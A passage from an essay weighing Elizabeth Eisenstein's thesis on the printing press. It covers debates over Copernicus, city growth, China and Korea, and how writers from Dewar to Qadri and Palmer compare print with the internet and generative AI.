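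Febvre and Martin held that printing did not speed up the adoption of new theories, and cited Copernicus's *De revolutionibus*, which appeared in 1543 and did not reach a second edition until 1566. Eisenstein answered that astronomers widely used the Prutenic Tables, a complete set of astronomical tables that Erasmus Reinhold based on the book and published in 1551. Later, Johannes Kepler used John Napier's printed logarithms to construct his own planetary tables.

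The tables prove only part of her point, because an astronomer could use Reinhold's numbers to find Mars without believing that the earth moved. *Activation and Alignment* (Sticker, 2026) notes that Copernicus's system circulated widely as a tool for calculation while universities went on teaching Ptolemy. Eisenstein was therefore right that the second edition is a bad measure of how far Copernicus's work had spread, but Febvre and Martin were right that few people had adopted his theory.

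Eisenstein herself mentions a similar delay in a footnote. Gerardus Mercator published his world map in 1569, but his projection remained little known until Edward Wright published rules for constructing it in 1599. Readers could own an exact copy of the map without knowing how to draw another on the same projection.

Meanwhile the old astronomy remained in print. The usual university introduction was the *Sphere* of Johannes de Sacrobosco, a thirteenth-century account of an earth-centred universe. The Sphaera project at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science has collected 359 editions of textbooks containing or based on it, printed between 1472 and 1650. Copernicus's book had three editions in that time. These numbers show that most students of astronomy were reading the old theory, though Eisenstein's argument does not require the new one to have outsold it.

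Sticker gives printing a much smaller part and does not include it among his six necessary conditions for the Scientific Revolution. He treats it as a background precondition and as one of several channels, along with letters and instrument-makers' workshops, through which methods spread. He puts more weight on investigators who felt compelled to solve puzzles and on institutions that made their standards compulsory. At Padua, for example, Andreas Vesalius changed the teaching of anatomy from commentary on old texts to dissection, and his successors had to continue the practice.

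Sticker's most relevant case for Eisenstein is Santorio Santorio, a professor of medicine at Padua who measured fevers and the weight the body loses through perspiration. His book on this went through more than 55 reprints in 150 years. But when he resigned in 1624, his successor was chosen for political reasons, and the university never made his methods a requirement of the post. Sticker concludes that a method can remain optional even when the book describing it is widely read.

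That is a good argument against relying on circulation alone. But a book that still inspired experiments a century and a half later is also a good example of preservation in Eisenstein's sense. Sticker's two successful cases, one in Padua and Venice and the other in Oxford and London, both came after printing, so they cannot show that the same institutions would have succeeded without it.

Historians also continue to debate when, where and even whether a recognizably scientific outlook emerged in this period, according to *The Information Revolution in Early Modern Europe*. Many recent scholars stress how hard early investigators tried to reconcile their findings with older traditions. If the change was gradual, it looks less like the effect of any single innovation.

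### City growth, and the comparison with China

Economists have looked for effects of printing on the size of cities. Jeremiah Dittmar, in *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), found that cities that acquired a press in the fifteenth century grew about 60 per cent faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities. They had not been growing faster beforehand. Dittmar also used distance from Mainz to check the result, so Zhao's objection applies to that part of the study.

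Dittmar's result is evidence that printing had large effects, but not that it had the effects Eisenstein described. A press could help a city grow by printing books that taught merchants arithmetic and bookkeeping, or by attracting paper-makers and other tradesmen, without changing what any astronomer thought. Important ideas also came from small places. Luther taught in the minor town of Wittenberg, and Copernicus worked for a cathedral on the Baltic coast.

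Learning and practical invention may not have begun to reinforce each other until much later. Koschnick (2026), in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, used a language model to compare about 300,000 English book titles and patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. In the early seventeenth century, theoretical works that drew on practical ones and practical works that drew on theory were no more innovative than others in their field, and sometimes less so. They became more innovative than others only around 1740. Koschnick calls the press an important precondition, but it was almost three hundred years old by then, so something else must explain the timing.

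China had printing much earlier, so it provides a longer test. In 1946 Joseph Needham, the historian of Chinese science, asked why modern science and technology had not developed in China. He mainly blamed the lack of a rich and powerful merchant class, and did not mention printing. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books blamed the lack of an alphabet, and added that Chinese printers mostly worked from carved wooden blocks, which was slow and expensive.

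The reviewer probably exaggerated the cost. A printer could store carved blocks and print more copies whenever buyers appeared, whereas a European printer usually had to set the type again. Matteo Ricci, a Jesuit who lived in China from 1582, was struck by how many books there were and how cheaply they sold. Korea is also a problem for the explanation, because Koreans were printing with metal type by 1377 and had an alphabet from the 1440s, yet printing did not have the effects there that it had in Europe. The Korean government dominated printing and mostly used Chinese characters, and Korea lacked the competing commercial workshops that Eisenstein had in mind.

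Sticker points to the Chinese civil service examinations, which tested knowledge of the Confucian classics and were the main route to office and status. Ambitious scholars therefore had little reason to study nature. But in the seventeenth century, scholars such as Gu Yanwu developed exacting methods for correcting and dating ancient texts, and their successors tried to be more precise still. Eisenstein would have expected this kind of cumulative scholarship from a society with plenty of printed books, though here it was applied to the subject the examinations tested.

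## How the thesis is used in arguments about artificial intelligence

People applied Eisenstein's book to computers long before generative AI. The most detailed early attempt was *The Information Age and the Printing Press* (Dewar, 1998), from the American policy research institute RAND. It compared printing with the internet and drew lessons for governments. Dewar relied heavily on Eisenstein's book, which he called the only comprehensive attempt to study the impact of the press.

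### From the press to the internet

Dewar considered printing the first true "one-to-many" medium and networked computers the first "many-to-many" one, and thought nothing in between had mattered as much. He described how printing had changed the way people preserve, find, own and acquire knowledge, usually in Eisenstein's terms, and then a further change to each that networks made possible. Early publishers had asked readers for corrections and put them in the next edition, and members of online discussion groups similarly kept correcting their lists of frequently asked questions. Full-text search was the successor to printed indexes. These comparisons work well because a network, like a press, mostly carried what people had written. The method was less reliable for prediction. Dewar concluded that copyright would not work on networked computers, but courts still enforce it there.

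Dewar expected, based on the history of printing, that the internet's effects would be profound, take decades to become clear and be mostly unintended. He supported the last point with Eisenstein's comparison of Erasmus and Copernicus. Erasmus set out to correct the text of the Bible and Copernicus to help reform the calendar, both traditional aims, but their work helped to divide the Church and overturn the accepted picture of the universe. Since no one could foresee such results, Dewar wanted governments to leave the internet unregulated and to try out policies on a small scale.

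Eisenstein's book does not support the advice about regulation. Dewar based it on the claim that countries that suppressed printing had fallen behind. He cited the Islamic empires that kept presses out until the nineteenth century, and the Catholic censorship that left Dutch Protestants to print much of the new science. He took the non-European cases from other historians, since Eisenstein had left them out. But these countries differed in many ways besides their treatment of printers. Adrian Johns, in a book published the same year, argued that guild rules and policing had helped to make print trustworthy, which is another reason to doubt the lesson.

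Dewar acknowledged that he had spent four weeks on his paper, called it "speculation of the highest order" and said that Eisenstein had barely discussed the harm printing did, such as propaganda wars. He also acknowledged that his summaries of her arguments about the Renaissance, the Reformation and science drew heavily on reviews of her book. As a result, his paper repeats the reviewer Robert Kingdon's claim that in an important sense "print caused the Reformation". This is close to Eisenstein's boldest statement on the subject, but it leaves out her more cautious phrase "among the causes".

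Dewar and Ang returned to the comparison in *The cultural consequences of printing and the internet*, an essay in a 2007 volume on Eisenstein's work. They wrote that her book was mainly valuable for understanding early modern Europe, but also helped them think about internet policy, where much was uncertain.

By then the comparison was common. Publishers brought out *From Gutenberg to the Global Information Infrastructure* in 2000, *From Gutenberg to Google* in 2006 and *From Gutenberg to Zuckerberg* in 2011. The comparison helps a company looking for investors by suggesting that a great change is coming and that the company owns part of it. It is also hard to refute, because in popular use "the printing press" can stand for everything that happened in Europe afterwards, so almost any prediction has a precedent.

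### AI as the new printing press

Many arguments about AI depend on very little of Eisenstein's thesis. Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* argues that AI can no longer be contained, just as printing could not be, because other craftsmen could copy Gutenberg's design and anyone can now obtain one of more than 8,000 open-source generative models. The essay adds that presses produced more books in their first fifty years than scribes had in the previous thousand. Dewar had used nearly the same figure, but noted that it was only a rough order of magnitude and that hard statistics were scarce. Eisenstein had been more cautious still, and said there were no totals even for the last fifty years before print.

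The Preamble's *The Next Enlightenment* compares the effects of printing and generative AI on costs. It argues that book prices fell by as much as 60 per cent within several decades of Gutenberg, and that generative AI has now removed human labour's limit on producing essays, images and computer code. This may well be right, but the argument relies only on printing having been cheaper than copying, not on Eisenstein's thesis.

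The media scholar Jeff Jarvis, quoted by the World Economic Forum (2024), says that people at first distrusted print because anyone could produce a pamphlet and readers could not tell where it came from, so they put more trust in people they knew. He sees a parallel with current worries about AI. His account of early print is much closer to Johns's than to Eisenstein's.

In *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing*, Hua (2026) treats printing as one of five earlier changes in how people produced text, from the first writing to the touchscreen. Hua predicts that speech and gesture will replace the keyboard as the standard way of working in offices, because AI can turn them into finished documents. Hua expects checking text to then become the main work, and calls this the "verification bottleneck".

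The most careful of these works is *AI is (not) the new* (2026), by Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton, three researchers at Google. They complain that people who call AI a new printing press rarely specify which property of the press they mean. It could be the number of copies, the challenge to established authorities or the speed of change, and each would suggest a different policy. They cite a 2025 article in *Science* by Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans, whose title describes large AI models as "cultural and social technologies". That description suggests a comparison with print but leaves open what the two have in common.

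Qadri and colleagues propose separating a technology's structural consequences, which follow from how it works, from its contingent ones, which depend on what people and institutions do. In their discussion of printing, where they cite Eisenstein, they count the mass production of identical texts as structural and the division of the Catholic Church as contingent, because the division also required translators and princes willing to protect reformers.

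The distinction is useful, but it does not fit Eisenstein's book very well. They say that presses made "perfectly identical" texts and permanently ended the errors of hand-copying, whereas Eisenstein acknowledged that copies varied and that printers multiplied mistakes. She also gave the press a larger part in starting the Reformation than they do. They admit that people can reasonably dispute where to draw the distinction. Johns, a critic of Eisenstein, would object that reliable copies were contingent too.

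### Comparing the mechanisms

Dissemination is the part of Eisenstein's thesis that applies most easily to AI, at least in terms of quantity. AI makes text far cheaper to produce, and it can explain difficult works to people who could not have read them alone. But Eisenstein was more interested in what happened when a reader could compare several texts and see where they disagreed. A library catalogue or search engine leads its user to separate sources, each with an author and a context. Qadri and colleagues point out that a language model instead produces a single answer from patterns in a huge body of text. Claims from a scientific journal and a chat forum may appear in the same style.

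If Copernicus had received a summary of ancient astronomy that played down its contradictions, he might have had less reason to notice them. The best reply is that he could have asked for the contradictions, and that an AI model can compare more texts than any scholar could read. In that case, the effect will depend on whether people ask for contradictions.

The parallel between print and AI is weaker for standardization. Owners of the same printed edition could turn to the same page and find the same text. Millions of people may use the same AI model, but it can answer the same question differently each time, so two users don't have a shared text to consult unless one sends the other a saved answer.

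This matters most for correcting mistakes. A printed list of errata served every owner of the edition, but someone who finds an error in a chatbot's answer has usually corrected only that answer, and the next user must check again. This is a good reason to take Hua's verification bottleneck seriously. A company can retrain its model to improve everyone's answers, but users cannot look up what has changed, as readers of a new edition could.

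AI may make opinions more uniform even though its wording varies. According to Qadri and colleagues, a model tends to repeat what was common in its training text and does not show the user which views were in the minority. This is closer to what Eisenstein called amplification and reinforcement, one of the less famous features on her list, in which the same messages are repeated in book after book.

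Language models seem to reverse what Eisenstein called fixity. She valued print because it kept a text the same long enough for scholars to improve it, while a language model rewords what it learned in training every time someone asks. If people publish these versions and later models learn from them, errors could build up much as they did when scribes made copies of copies.

But a bad scribe was dangerous because the better manuscript might then be lost, whereas a chatbot that garbles Ptolemy doesn't change the printed editions. AI threatens preservation only if readers stop going back to the originals, or can no longer find them among all the generated text. Readers can also save a chatbot's answer, which is then as fixed as any other computer file.

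The loss of sources is a more serious problem. Qadri and colleagues argue that because a model breaks its training text into fragments and learns statistical patterns from them, citations added afterwards cannot fully restore the link to a source. Systems that retrieve documents and then write an answer from them reduce the loss but do not remove it. Jarvis's history gives some grounds for hope, since readers eventually found ways to judge print. But even an anonymous pamphlet had a writer and a printer whom the authorities could look for, while a sentence from a language model may have no single source. Qadri and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, using models only to search and summarize fixed databases that people can inspect. AI would then depend on the kind of stable record that Eisenstein thought print had created.

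The comparison between AI and the printing press is weakest on authorship, because a press writes nothing. Printers edited books and added indexes, but Copernicus had to do the astronomy. By contrast, in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026), he found it with the company's AI system, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

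AI may be even more important than printing, as defenders of the comparison can reply, but that would make printing a worse guide to what happens next. Eisenstein thought that new pictures of the world took about a century to appear because scholars first had to reprint and compare the old ones. Dewar relied on this delay when he predicted that the internet's effects would take decades to emerge. There is much less reason to expect such a delay from AI, which can produce new results itself.

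### Claims the book does not make

In *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge*, Drimmer (2025), a historian of art and books, attacks the title's slogan, which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and others use to promote AI. She observes that critics usually dispute what the slogan implies about AI but not its claim about printing. If pressing words onto a surface democratized knowledge, she argues, then Mesopotamian seals did so thousands of years earlier. If Gutenberg's machine did, it also needed paper, roads, boats and people who could already read, since investors would hardly have put so much money into a product without customers. She adds that printing made a commodity cheaper, which is different from giving people a share in political power, and that much of what printers sold was not knowledge.

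She is right about the slogan. Her weakest point is about scale, where she objects mainly to the word "democratized". The large fall in the cost of copying mattered whatever one calls it, and a defender could instead say that printing let more people own books.

Eisenstein could accept most of this criticism, since she had made several of the same points herself. But Drimmer's point about customers counts against her, because it is another form of Schlatter's complaint that she treated printing as a cause that had no causes of its own.

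Writers who cite the book as a source on mass literacy have mistaken its subject. Eisenstein (2005) again limits that subject to the learned in the introduction to her shorter version. Even Dewar, who made large claims for the press, noted that the idea of universal literacy took hold only in the industrial era.

The book offers a little more support to those who blame printing for the wars of religion and fear that AI will cause similar conflict. Eisenstein thought that print had hardened religious divisions, and Dewar quotes her as writing that it "fanned the flames of religious zeal and bigotry". But in the same sentence she credits printing with encouraging toleration, and she left political history for another book. Her book is no authority on why rulers went to war. Some people also credit the press with the industrial revolution or blame it for the books of twentieth-century dictators,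 but these came well after the roughly two centuries she studied.

### One revolution or several

The historian and novelist Ada Palmer has a different objection, that people count too many revolutions. In *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (Liu, Palmer and Erkers, 2026), an interview in the magazine Asterisk, she recalls people in Silicon Valley asking her whether they are living through the sixth such revolution, each ten years after the last. She tells them there has been only one, the computer, and that the personal computer, the internet, the mobile phone, social media and generative AI are stages of it, just as pamphlets and newspapers were later effects of Gutenberg's press. She thinks analysts of Silicon Valley pay too much attention to the past five years and too little to the past twenty.

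The novelist Ken Liu, who took part in the same interview, suspects that the comparison also serves as an excuse. People making large changes can present themselves as agents of history, which makes it seem pointless to complain about what they do. Palmer agrees that history told as a story of great forces leaves almost no one with a choice. This criticism applies less to Eisenstein's book than to the popular story, because her printers were businessmen who decided what to publish.

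The strongest answer to Palmer is that pamphlets and newspapers multiplied human writing, whereas generative AI can write. No mobile phone of 2005 could have helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But AI depends on computers and on the text that people put online, so one can accept that it does something new and still call it a stage of a longer change. Palmer's way of counting helps explain where AI came from but is less useful for predicting its effects.

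In *Diálogo con Elizabeth Eisenstein* (Ralón, 2012), Eisenstein treated the computer as part of the revolution that printing began, rather than as the start of a new one, as Palmer does. Asked about her "unacknowledged revolution", she said the phrase was probably out of date, partly because new media had made people curious about old ones. She described the rapid spread of printing shops as a revolution in itself, which also began a "long revolution" in the output of printed matter. Iron and steam presses had accelerated that long revolution, she said, and personal computers and photocopiers were accelerating it again.

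Eisenstein was thinking of computers as machines that produce more paper. She told Ralón that computers had delete keys, but that there was no easy way to cancel the unlimited production of print. She also said that many kinds of media existed side by side, especially in universities. In the 2005 edition of her shorter book, according to its publisher, she similarly argues that the cumulative processes that began with printing will probably continue despite newer technologies. In the introduction, she suggests that historians felt overwhelmed more by the growing rate of publication than by audiovisual media. She treats McLuhan's disorderly book about the end of print as a symptom of too much print.

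These remarks have little to do with generative AI. Eisenstein learned to use a word processor only after she retired in 1988, and she died in 2016, several years before chatbots came into wide use. But she told Ralón that she was less interested in "understanding media" in general than in how one particular new medium was related to different kinds of historical change. The work of Qadri and colleagues, who ask how a language model affects the way people find and summarize texts, is much closer to that approach than essays that start with the price of books and go on to predict a new Enlightenment.
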